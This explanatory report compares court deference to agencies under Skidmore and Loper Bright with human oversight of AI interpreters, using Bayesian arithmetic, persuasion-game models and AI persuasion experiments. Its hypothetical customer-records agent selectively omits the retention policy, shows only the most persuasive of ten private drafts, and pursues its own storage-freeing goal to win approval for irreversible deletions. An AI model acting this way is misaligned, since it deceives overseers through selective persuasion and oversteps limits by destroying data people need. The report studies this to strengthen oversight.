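# Persuasiveness as a test of trust when an AI interpreter argues better than its overseer

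## The power to persuade, and an AI that explains its reading of an instruction

An AI system that acts on instructions has to decide what they mean. When an instruction has more than one possible meaning, or reading, the system chooses one, and a modern language model can also give reasons for its choice. A system that does this is an AI interpreter. The overseer is the person or weaker system that reviews the AI's reading before relying on it, and has to decide how much weight to give it.

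One natural policy is to give an AI's reading of an instruction as much weight as its reasons justify, without treating the AI's word alone as decisive. United States courts have applied a similar policy since 1944 to government agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. The policy is appealing for overseeing AI because a reviewer can benefit from a system that knows more than she does without handing over the decision. But it assumes that she can tell good reasons from bad ones, and that assumption becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at arguing than she is. How well the policy works at that point is an open question. The legal history is a good place to start, because judges and scholars still disagree about what the policy requires of them.

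### Waiting time at the Swift plant

The test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a wage dispute. Seven employees of the Swift and Company packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, sued under the Fair Labor Standards Act for about $77,000 in overtime, damages and legal fees. During the day they looked after fire equipment, ran elevators or stood in as relief firemen. They also agreed to spend three and a half to four nights a week in the company's fire hall, or within hailing distance, in case of an alarm. Alarms were rare and no fire broke out during the period, so the men spent the nights sleeping or amusing themselves with the hall's pool table, domino table and radio. The company paid them fifty cents, later sixty-four, for each alarm they answered. The trial court held as a matter of law that the waiting time was not work, and remarked that pursuing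 "such pleasurable occupations" is not work.

Congress had left such cases to the courts, but it had also created an Administrator of the Wage and Hour Division, who could study conditions in industry and ask courts for injunctions against employers who broke the law. To know when to sue, he had to form a view of what the Act meant, which he published in a bulletin. Both parties in *Skidmore* wanted a simple rule that counted either all of the hours or none. The Administrator thought the answer depended on how free the employee was to get on with his private life while on call, and on how many hours he went at a stretch without active work. In a brief to the Court, he argued that the men's sleeping and eating time at the fire hall should not count, because alarms hardly ever interrupted it and they would have slept and ate anyway, but that the other hours should, because nothing in the record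 suggested that the men would have chosen to spend them that way.

Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court, had to decide how much weight a judge should give a view like this. Congress had given no guidance. The Administrator had held no adversary hearing, and his rulings did not bind a trial judge as a higher court's would. But he had investigated more broadly, and had more specialised experience, than a judge is likely to in a single case. Jackson therefore treated the rulings as a body of informed judgment on which courts could draw. The weight of a ruling in a particular case would depend on how thoroughly the Administrator had considered the question, whether his reasoning was valid, whether the ruling fitted his earlier and later statements, and whatever else gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

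That last phrase distinguishes power to persuade from power to control, and the rest of the argument depends on this distinction. A reading with power to control binds the reviewer even if she would have read the text differently, while one with power to persuade has only the weight its reasons earn. A reviewer can more or less judge thoroughness and validity, two of Jackson's factors, from the argument in front of her. To judge consistency, she needs a record of what the interpreter said on other occasions. Experience is a fact about the interpreter that a well-made argument cannot establish.

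The Court reversed without awarding the overtime. The trial judge had wrongly assumed that waiting time could not be work, so the Court sent the case back for him to find the facts. The order decided less than Zaic (2026) suggests in *The Skidmore Compromise*, which describes the Court as siding with the Administrator's interpretation. Jackson set out the factors but never applied them to the fire-hall reading, which is one reason lawyers still argue about how to use them.

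### What *Loper Bright* changed

A stronger rule overshadowed *Skidmore* for forty years. In *Chevron* (1984), the Court told judges to ask first whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If it had not, the agency in charge of the statute had power to control, because judges had to accept any permissible reading it gave, even one they would not have reached themselves.

The Supreme Court (2024) ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring-fishing companies had objected to a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and two appeals courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of six, overruled *Chevron* because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 directs the reviewing court to decide all relevant questions of law. He reasoned that a statute has a best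 meaning whether or not an agency is involved, that the court's job is to find it, and that an interpretation is not permissible "if it is not the best".

Roberts kept *Skidmore*, however, and quoted Jackson's factors with approval. An agency's reading may be especially informative, he wrote, where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, or where the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has stuck to it since. He also left Congress free to give an agency discretion openly, for instance by authorising it to define a term. In that case the court polices the limits of the grant. (An employer can do the same with an AI agent by telling it to use its own judgment, and the argument is then about how far that permission goes.)

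With *Chevron* gone, an agency that wants its reading to count for more than any other litigant's has to rely mainly on *Skidmore*, and courts disagree about what *Skidmore* offers. Justice Elena Kagan predicted in her dissent that judges who had disagreed about which statutes were ambiguous would now disagree about what "respect" for an agency requires. A year later, Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) found the federal appeals courts diverging. The Ninth Circuit had held that the Board of Immigration Appeals was entitled to *Skidmore* deference for its rule on which theft offences can trigger deportation. Michael Kagan, a law professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thought the judges had adopted the Board's rule without working out the best reading themselves. The Fourth Circuit had vacated a ruling because the trial court never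 examined how persuasive the Bureau of Prisons' reading was. The Fifth Circuit had wondered whether *Skidmore* does anything at all.

### Weight for the reasons or weight for the source

McGinnis and Pillari argue in *Against Deferential Skidmore* (2026) that these courts are choosing between two doctrines that share a name. Under "educational" *Skidmore*, the court treats an agency's view as useful information and credits it to the extent that its reasons and sources would persuade if anyone else had offered them. Under "deferential" *Skidmore*, the court gives the view extra weight because it comes from the agency. If the agency's reading would carry less weight with the agency's name removed from the brief, the judge is probably applying the deferential version.

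They hold that only the educational version is lawful, though they acknowledge that most scholars think the deferential one has survived. Much of their case concerns the text and history of the 1946 Act and has no bearing on AI, but one argument does. They point out that experts inside an agency already have to explain what they know to the officials who write the rule, so the experts can explain it to a judge as well. If reasons can convey expertise in full, the judge has no unexplained expertise left to defer to. They make an exception for officials who were in government when the statute passed, since those people knew things that a modern judge cannot recover.

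For an AI interpreter, the disagreement would be over this premise about explanation. A system may have gone through more records than its overseer could read in a year, so a two-page justification is at best a selection. The overseer can judge that selection on its merits, but she cannot judge the omitted material in the same way. An appeal to deference is in effect a request that she trust the system about what it left out.

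Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod raised a blunter objection in the Fifth Circuit's *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* (2024). A fast-food operator in Austin had challenged a Labor Department rule that white-collar employees must earn a minimum salary to be exempt from overtime rules. Elrod upheld the rule, but wrote that *Loper Bright* "seems" to leave no room for *Skidmore* deference, because an agency's reading needs no deference if it is the best one and lacks the power to persuade if it is not. She expressly left the point undecided, and added that if *Skidmore* has any effect, it favoured the Department, which had issued such rules for more than eighty years. McGinnis and Pillari overstate the passage by citing it as though the court had adopted this view.

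Elrod's dilemma seems right for a judge who already knows which reading is best, because nobody else's opinion of it then matters. It has less force for a judge who is still deciding, because an experienced official's view can be evidence about which reading is best, just as a colleague's answer to a long sum is evidence about the total. It does not help a reviewer who lacks the time, documents or skill to find the best reading unaided. Overseers of capable AI systems will often be in that position, since they would have little use for the AI's view if they could easily work out every reading themselves.

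As a compromise, Zaic proposes that courts use the agency's reading only as a tiebreaker, when every other method of interpretation has left two readings equally strong. That rule would be awkward for an AI, because an interpreter that argues well may be able to make a weak reading look as strong as its rival, and so help create the tie that is then decided in its favor.

### Why an agent has to interpret at all

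*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains why instructions to an AI agent need interpretation. Kolt uses the term for a system that takes a goal, plans how to reach it and acts through software tools, with limited human supervision. In his example, a user tells an agent to make a million dollars on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether there are implicit limits on its conduct, when it should come back for consent, or whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. The agent has to act on some answer to these questions.

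Gaps like these have several causes. People leave out things they care about, and Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising the stated goal will often push what they left out to an extreme. Designers also fail to foresee the situations an agent will meet. A user can't close every gap in advance, because the more tightly she controls each step, the less she gains by delegating. Economists and lawyers know this problem well from employees, company directors and other human agents. Kolt traces the worry about machines to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for anyone to step in, its makers had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted.

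*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges. Both extend language to cases that nobody described beforehand, and both sometimes face several answers that fit the past equally well. The *Skidmore* comparison instead likens the model to the Administrator. The model reads the instruction first and acts on its reading or recommends it, and somebody else decides how much that reading should count. The two comparisons are compatible, but they call for treating the model's reading differently, because a judge's reading binds the parties, while the Administrator had to earn his influence case by case.

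Neither Kolt nor Caputo proposes *Skidmore* weight for an AI's readings in his framework. Kolt builds on the economics of principals and agents and the common law of agency, and Caputo on theories of adjudication, chiefly those of Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein. The idea that an overseer might weigh an AI's reading as a court weighs a government agency's is therefore an analogy this report is testing, not an established proposal.

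### The customer records

Suppose a company tells an agent to "remove customer records we no longer need". Read narrowly, the instruction covers closed accounts that are past the retention period set by company policy. Read broadly, it covers every account that has been inactive for a year. The agent favours the broad reading and argues for it to a manager who has not read the retention policy. It argues that needing a record means having a use for it, and nobody has used these records for a year. It adds that each one costs money to store and would be a liability if someone broke into the database.

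The manager could go through Jackson's factors. The agent does well on thoroughness, since it can list every table it searched and every account it would delete. Its reasoning is also orderly, but it starts from the general meaning of "need", and the company's policy may already specify what it needs to keep. The manager cannot tell from the argument whether the agent read the policy and thought it irrelevant, read it and left it out, or never opened it. To check consistency, she would have to find out how the agent interpreted similar instructions last month. As for experience, the agent knows the database far better than she does but may know much less about why the company keeps dormant accounts.

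A manager who follows educational *Skidmore* credits each of the agent's reasons as far as it convinces her. One who follows the deferential version also gives some weight to the agent's knowledge of the database. One who accepts Elrod's point opens the policy and works out the best reading herself, after which the agent's advocacy hardly matters. This is the safest approach, but also the one that saves her the least time. Wrongly accepting the broad reading is the worse mistake, because the company would delete the records of current customers, perhaps beyond recovery, whereas wrongly accepting the narrow one would keep some useless records in storage for a while.

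She is also in a weaker position than the court she is imitating. A judge who applies *Skidmore* has the statute in front of her and hears from parties who want opposite results. Roberts relied on this in *Loper Bright* when he argued that courts can handle technical questions, since the parties and the outside groups that file briefs know the subject and give the judge their views. The manager hears from one agent, about a policy she has not read, and finds its case convincing. The agent could probably have written her a convincing case for the narrow reading too, if it had favoured that one.

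## When being persuaded is evidence that a reading is right

The manager in the customer-records example has read the agent's argument for the broad reading and finds it convincing. How much that should raise her confidence depends on how often arguments for wrong readings also convince her. If they convince her as often as arguments for right readings do, even a strong conviction is no evidence that the broad reading is right.

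Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before she reads the argument, that the agent's reading is right. Let a be the rate at which she accepts right readings and b the rate at which she accepts wrong ones. The probability that a reading she has accepted is right is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The numerator is the share of all cases in which the agent is right and she accepts. The denominator is the share in which she accepts at all. Suppose p is 0.7, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. Out of 100 instructions, the agent reads 70 correctly, and she accepts 56 of those readings. It misreads 30, and she accepts 6 of those. So 56 of her 62 acceptances are right, and accepting should raise her confidence from 0.70 to about 0.90.

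It is easier to see what a and b contribute if the probabilities are put as odds. Before the argument the odds that the reading is right are 7 to 3. Acceptance multiplies them by a/b, here 4, which gives 28 to 3, or 0.90 again. Only the ratio matters for this purpose: a manager who accepts 40 per cent of right readings and 10 per cent of wrong ones learns exactly as much from an acceptance as one who accepts 80 and 20. (She learns less from a rejection. In the 80/20 case a rejected reading still has a 0.37 chance of being right, and in the 40/10 case 0.61.)

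The dispute over *Skidmore* that McGinnis and Pillari describe fits this formula fairly well. The weight an overseer gives the source goes into p, the probability she would assign to the agent's reading before hearing any reasons, and the weight she gives the reasons goes into a/b. Elrod's judge has already found the best reading unaided, so p is 0 or 1 and no value of a/b can change it.

### The best of ten drafts

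Now suppose the agent privately drafts ten arguments for its reading, works out which one the manager will find most convincing, and shows her only that one. Each draft still has a 0.8 chance of persuading her if the reading is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, independently of the others. She now rejects a wrong reading only if all ten drafts would have failed, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 0.11. So b, the probability that she accepts a wrong reading, is about 0.89, and a, the probability that she accepts a right one, is almost exactly 1. The ratio of a to b drops from 4 to 1.12, so her acceptance justifies raising her confidence only from 0.70 to about 0.72.

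| Drafts the agent chooses from | a | b | a/b | Confidence after acceptance, p = 0.7 | Confidence after acceptance, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2.7 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 5 | nearly 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The manager still sees one argument, and if she doesn't know about the other nine, she will go on treating her acceptance as worth 0.90. This can happen without the agent lying, since every sentence in the winning draft may be true.

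The selection causes the harm, but seeing more arguments would help her. If she read two drafts picked at random and both persuaded her, the odds that the reading is right would rise sixteenfold and her confidence would reach 0.97.

The same arithmetic applies to medical research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated the chance that a claimed finding is true from the odds before the study, the study's power to detect a real effect (which corresponds to a) and its false-positive rate (which corresponds to b). In his example, investigators test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. A significant result from one study with 60 per cent power raises the probability that a link is real from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run the study and one success is enough to announce the link, he puts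 the probability at 1.5 in 10,000. His own formula gives about 2.5 in 10,000, but either way most of the twelvefold gain is lost. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that findings are more likely to be true when several studies replicate them.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis had chosen a mathematical model in which no study, however good, could supply more than modest evidence. A similar objection could be made to the formula above, which records only whether the manager accepts an argument, not how convincing she found it. If the arguments she finds overwhelming are more often right, she has more evidence than a and b suggest. But an agent that picks its drafts for their effect on her would also make the strength of her conviction a less reliable signal.

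The independence assumption is the weakest part of the ten-draft example. Ten drafts written by one model for one reader about one database will share most of their premises. If the manager rejects the first because she remembers a customer who orders every second Christmas, she will probably reject the other nine for the same reason. In the extreme case where the drafts all succeed or all fail together, ten are no better than one, and her confidence stays at 0.90.

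A middle case may be more realistic. Suppose that half of all wrong readings have a flaw that the manager would spot however the agent presented them, and that in the other half each draft has a 0.4 chance of persuading her. A single draft then gets a wrong reading past her 20 per cent of the time. Ten drafts raise that chance, b, only to about 0.50, because no draft can persuade her of a reading in the first half, and her confidence after acceptance is about 0.82. Her protection comes from the share of wrong readings that she can reject from her own knowledge. The ten-draft figures assume that the agent predicts perfectly which draft will persuade her. An agent that picked a draft at random would gain nothing from writing ten.

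### Skill and motive

So far the agent's readings have been right seven times in ten. Suppose instead that they are right only three times in ten, because the agent pursues its own ends and favours broad readings whether or not they fit what the company wants. Its developer might, for example, have rewarded it for freeing storage space. If the agent writes a single draft and the manager accepts the reading, her confidence that it is right rises from 0.30 to about 0.63. If the agent shows her the best of ten drafts, her confidence rises only to about 0.32.

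The agent's motive lowered p but didn't change the manager's ability to tell good arguments from bad, and in the single-draft case her acceptance still moved the odds fourfold. The agent's skill lowered a/b, and would have done so no matter how loyal the agent was.

These problems need different remedies. To deal with motive, the manager needs to know what the agent stands to gain, or how often its readings have turned out right. Neither fact fixes a ratio near 1. An agent might sincerely want her to get the answer right and be able to argue brilliantly for whatever it believes. Its p is still 0.7, and reading its argument tells her almost nothing more. She might as well skip the argument and rely on the agent's record, which would be deferring to the source. An overseer who believes she is practising the educational version of *Skidmore* can end up in the deferential version without noticing,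 because the arguments have become too good for her to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

The failures can also compound, since an agent with an agenda has most reason to work hard on its weakest readings. Suppose it writes one draft when it is right and chooses from ten when it is wrong. Then a is 0.80, b is 0.89, and the ratio is below 1. If the manager's confidence starts at 0.70, being persuaded should lower it slightly, to 0.68.

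### Evidence the reviewer can check

Economists have studied advice from interested parties since around 1980, mostly with salesmen in mind. Their models have a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The models differ mainly in what the sender can do with that information.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more the buyer purchases. He may report or conceal any item, but he can't misreport it, either because the buyer can check the claim with a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom called this a persuasion game and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

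Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer, even though he could hide the bad data. Suppose independent testers score each product from 1 to 10 and every seller may show or hide his score. A seller with a 10 shows it. Buyers then know that a hidden score is at most 9, so a seller with a 9 does better to show it than to be grouped with sellers who scored lower. The same reasoning then applies to the 8, and so on down the scale. Harbaugh and To (2005) describe the result as a need to disclose mediocre and even bad news, since silence suggests that the truth is worse. The buyer applies what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, assuming that whatever the salesman withheld is as bad for the product as his report allows.

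This helps a reviewer who argues worse than the agent does. Suppose the manager knows that the company has a written retention policy, that the agent has read it, and that the agent wants to delete more records. The agent argues for the broad reading without mentioning the policy. The manager can infer, without opening the policy, that it weakens the case for the broad reading, however polished the argument is. She doesn't need a view about the agent's honesty either, because she can rely on some suspicion and the ability to check instead of trust.

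The result depends on strong assumptions, which Milgrom states. His buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". The manager usually can't. In the earlier example, she could not tell whether the agent had left the policy out or had never opened it, and that is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose there is an even chance that the policy favours the broad reading and a 60 per cent chance that the agent read it. The agent cites the policy if it has read it and the policy favours the broad reading, and otherwise stays silent. It is silent because it never read the policy in 40 per cent of cases, and because it read the policy and disliked the answer in another 30 per cent. Given silence, the chance that the policy favours the narrow reading is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Silence is still evidence against the broad reading, but it is weaker because the agent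 may never have read the policy.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's items. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst he has seen. The ten-draft case is similar, except that Milgrom's buyer knows how many items there are. Milgrom suggested modelling a salesman who could conceal that number, but did not explore the idea. A manager who does not know whether the agent wrote one draft or ten is like a buyer facing that salesman.

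A sceptic also has to know which way an arguer is likely to be biased. A buyer knows that a salesman wants to sell, so she can discount his claims in favour of buying. An overseer often isn't sure what an AI system is inclined towards, and assuming the worst doesn't help her until she knows which of two readings is worse from the agent's point of view.

A persuader who discloses every fact can still mislead, and this matters more for an interpreter than for a salesman. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer no new facts, only an interpretation of facts the audience already has. They assume that people find an interpretation more compelling the better it explains the data. An audience can then be badly misled even after hearing the true interpretation, if that interpretation happens to fit the past data poorly. Suppose the manager has the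 full access log, which shows no activity on the accounts for twelve months. The claim that nobody needs the accounts fits the log well. The true explanation, that some customers come back at odd intervals and the log misses telephone orders, fits it less well. She could choose the wrong reading even though no fact is hidden from her.

### Claims the reviewer can't check

Suppose the agent simply tells the manager that it has read the policy and the policy doesn't apply. She has no way to check, and the agent loses nothing by saying it. Economists call this cheap talk, and the standard treatment is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the sender can say anything. The receiver knows this and knows what the sender wants, so believes a message only to the extent that the sender would have no reason to send it if it were false.

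How much information the sender can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree. If they agree completely, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it. If they are exactly opposed, according to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the messages carry no information. Sobel and Crawford showed that when interests partly agree, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies.

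A numerical example shows how coarse the ranges can be. Suppose the share of dormant accounts that the company could safely delete is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and only the agent knows the figure. The agent always wants to delete ten percentage points more than the manager would, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the manager believed exact figures, the agent would add ten points to every one, so she can't believe them. At most, the agent can credibly send one of two messages. If it reports "less than 30 per cent", she deletes 15 per cent, the middle of that range, and if it reports "more than 30 per cent", she deletes 65. At exactly 30 the agent wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If their preferences differ by 25 points or more, the manager can learn nothing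 from the agent's messages.

A rational receiver in a cheap-talk model ignores eloquence, because a sender with a bad case can be just as eloquent. The model therefore describes real reviewers poorly, but it gives them a useful standard. A manager should not be persuaded by words that the agent would have produced whatever the truth was.

Most of what an AI interpreter offers lies between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum and studies senders who can lie but lose something by doing so. The manager could check a quotation from the policy in a minute, but she would have to ask every department to check the claim that no other department uses the records. The agent's reasons will include both sorts, and she should give more weight to those she can easily check, even if the others read equally well.

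### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

In the last of the standard models, the sender can neither lie nor conceal. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he investigated.

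The prosecutor can still win more often than the facts warrant. An investigation that uncovered the whole truth would lead to the conviction of only the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. He does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. In the earlier notation, a is 1 and b is 3/7, so a judge who sees an incriminating result should put the chance of guilt at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. Her reasoning is correct, but she gains nothing from the investigation, because she is right 70 per cent of the time, as she would be if she acquitted everyone.

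The prosecutor can't get more convictions than this, because if his investigation incriminated any more innocent people, an incriminating result would leave guilt less likely than not and the judge would stop convicting. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the same limit holds for other kinds of communication, including Milgrom's and Crawford and Sobel's, as long as the receiver reasons correctly. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and a rational judge needs at least even odds to convict, no sender can get her to convict more than 60 per cent of the time.

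Starting from the same prior, the self-interested agent with ten drafts persuades the manager about 92 per cent of the time, but only because she misjudges b, the chance that a wrong reading persuades her. If she knew how the agent worked, she would see that a reading she accepted had only a 0.32 chance of being right, and she would refuse to act on it. So when an AI persuades its overseers much more often than its accuracy justifies, that is evidence that they don't know how easily a wrong reading persuades them.

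The ceiling on how often a sender can persuade the receiver also drops as the receiver requires more certainty. Suppose that deleting live accounts is nine times as bad as keeping useless ones. The manager should then accept the broad reading only if she is at least 90 per cent sure, and any sender starting from a probability of 0.3 can persuade her at most a third of the time. With p at 0.7, a single draft just meets her threshold, at 0.903, but the best of two drafts does not.

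A prosecutor's commitment is harder to arrange with an AI. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to rules that support such commitment, including *Brady v. Maryland*, which obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and the requirement that researchers register the designs of clinical trials before enrolling anyone. An AI interpreter writes its argument after it has seen the records, and the overseer doesn't know what other arguments it considered. Kamenica (2019), a review of the field, limits the theory to decision-makers who understand how the information was produced. An overseer who sees only a finished argument lacks that understanding.

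### When a better arguer is a better guide

Skill could also make the test more reliable. In the ten-draft example, skill raised b far more than a because a was already high and independent drafts gave every wrong reading ten chances. But there is usually more to say for a right reading: a clause that settles the point, a record of what the company did last year, a good answer to the manager's worry. A better arguer finds and explains these, while an agent defending the wrong reading has to avoid them. When the subject is hard, a clumsy advocate for the right reading may fail because the manager can't follow him. Suppose she accepts only 40 per cent of right readings and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and a more skilful agent raises those rates to 90 and 15. The ratio between them rises from 4 to 6, and accepting a reading now raises her probability that it is right from 0.70 to 0.93. If skill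 generally has this effect, a better arguer is a better guide, and the *Skidmore* approach gets stronger as AI improves.

However, acceptance can become weaker evidence even if a gains more percentage points than b. A manager who already accepts 80 per cent of right readings can improve on that by a quarter at most, so if b rises from 0.20 to anything above 0.25, each acceptance is weaker evidence than before, whatever happens to a. Suppose the interpreter's skill raises a from 0.80 to 0.90 and b from 0.20 to 0.25. The manager now reaches the right answer in about 86 per cent of cases instead of 80. But her acceptances are slightly less reliable, and if a wrong deletion is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, her expected loss rises by about a tenth.

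Theory can't settle how a and b change when a more capable system argues to a real person, so the two rates have to be measured separately. Finding that people agree with an AI more often is not enough. Suppose that p is 0.7 and that the manager accepted 62 per cent of the agent's readings before an upgrade and 76 per cent after it. She may now accept every right reading and the same share of wrong ones as before, in which case a reading she accepts has a 0.92 probability of being right. Or she may accept the same share of right readings as before and two-thirds of the wrong ones, in which case the probability is 0.74.

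## What happens when an AI argues and nobody answers it

Most experiments on AI persuasion can't separate a from b because they use political questions, which have no answer key. They measure how far a conversation shifts a person's opinion, and by that measure AI systems now outdo the strongest human persuaders researchers have recruited. In fewer experiments, an AI argues for the right answer in some trials and the wrong one in others, and these come close to measuring the two rates. In most studies of both kinds, as in the customer-records example, one AI makes its case and nobody argues for the other side. AI safety researchers call this arrangement consultancy when the listener has to judge which answer is correct.

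### Against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, and registered their designs before collecting data. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics, and a persuader's effect is how many more points it shifted opinion than those chats did.

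The humans had a good chance to win. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job, moved it by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, increased it by 21 pence.

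Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Those debaters had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After training, they made about 50 per cent more claims, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

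This is awkward for a reviewer applying *Skidmore*, because thoroughness is one of Jackson's factors and a long list of claims looks thorough. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why the number of claims matters, but one possibility they raise is that people treat it as a sign of a strong case. If so, an overseer who gives credit for thoroughness may be responding to the same thing that makes the AI hard to resist. She could limit the length of the agent's submissions, but an AI under that limit still argued as well as coached champions. The experiment also doesn't show that a limit would help her tell right readings from wrong ones. The limit reduced persuasion in general, so it might lower a as much as b.

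The effects also faded: in a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. That matters for election campaigns, but it does little to help a manager who hears an AI's argument and approves a deletion the same afternoon.

An older model did less well in formal debates. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, entered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters scored each debate. The model won 51.2 per cent and ranked sixth of the 21 speakers. Raters generally scored it above the humans on clarity, confidence and formality but level with them on convincingness, evidence and originality. The weaker result could come from the model's age or from the format, in which a skilled human answered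 everything it said. The two studies differ in both, so comparing them can't show which one mattered.

### Arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on correctness. In the study, 888 people each took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and the others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A coin toss decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, as the persuader and replaced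 the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

| Who argued | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first study) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.8 |
| Nobody (follow-up) | 75.3% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
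| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 42.2% | 2.0 |

The rows for people who worked alone give a baseline. If a silent partner had favoured one of the two answers, a quiz-taker in the first study would have agreed with it 70.2 per cent of the time when it was right and 29.8 per cent when it was wrong, purely from her own knowledge. Claude's arguments raised both rates but raised the second proportionally more, so agreeing with Claude was weaker evidence than agreeing with a partner who said nothing. (The paper also reports how often quiz-takers complied with the persuader. On that measure the rate for right answers is higher, 88.6 per cent with Claude, and the ratios are 1.9 for Claude and 2.4 for humans, so Claude still comes out below the humans.)

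The persuaders argued for the right answer half of the time, so the average of the two conditions shows how the conversations affected accuracy overall. Quiz-takers with a human persuader answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly, the same as people working alone. Those with Claude answered 68.8 per cent correctly, a difference small enough to be noise.

A useful AI interpreter would be right far more than half of the time. If the quiz-takers' rates held for an AI that is right with probability p, they would answer correctly with probability 0.551 + 0.273p. With p at 0.7, they would be right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if they either worked alone or adopted every AI answer unread. With p at 0.9, they would be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if they adopted every answer unread. Weighing the arguments beats both alternatives only while the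 AI is right between about 55 and 76 per cent of the time. People would probably react differently to a partner they knew to be reliable, so the exact limits mean little. But they suggest that educational *Skidmore* is most useful with a moderately reliable adviser, and that its advantage over simple deference disappears as the adviser improves.

Quiz-takers went along with Claude's wrong answers less as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points with each question, while their compliance with its right answers didn't fall significantly. Those who saw through one of Claude's bad arguments, staying at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer, then went along with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time instead of 72.6. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues ran these analyses after seeing the results, so the findings are less secure than the main comparison.

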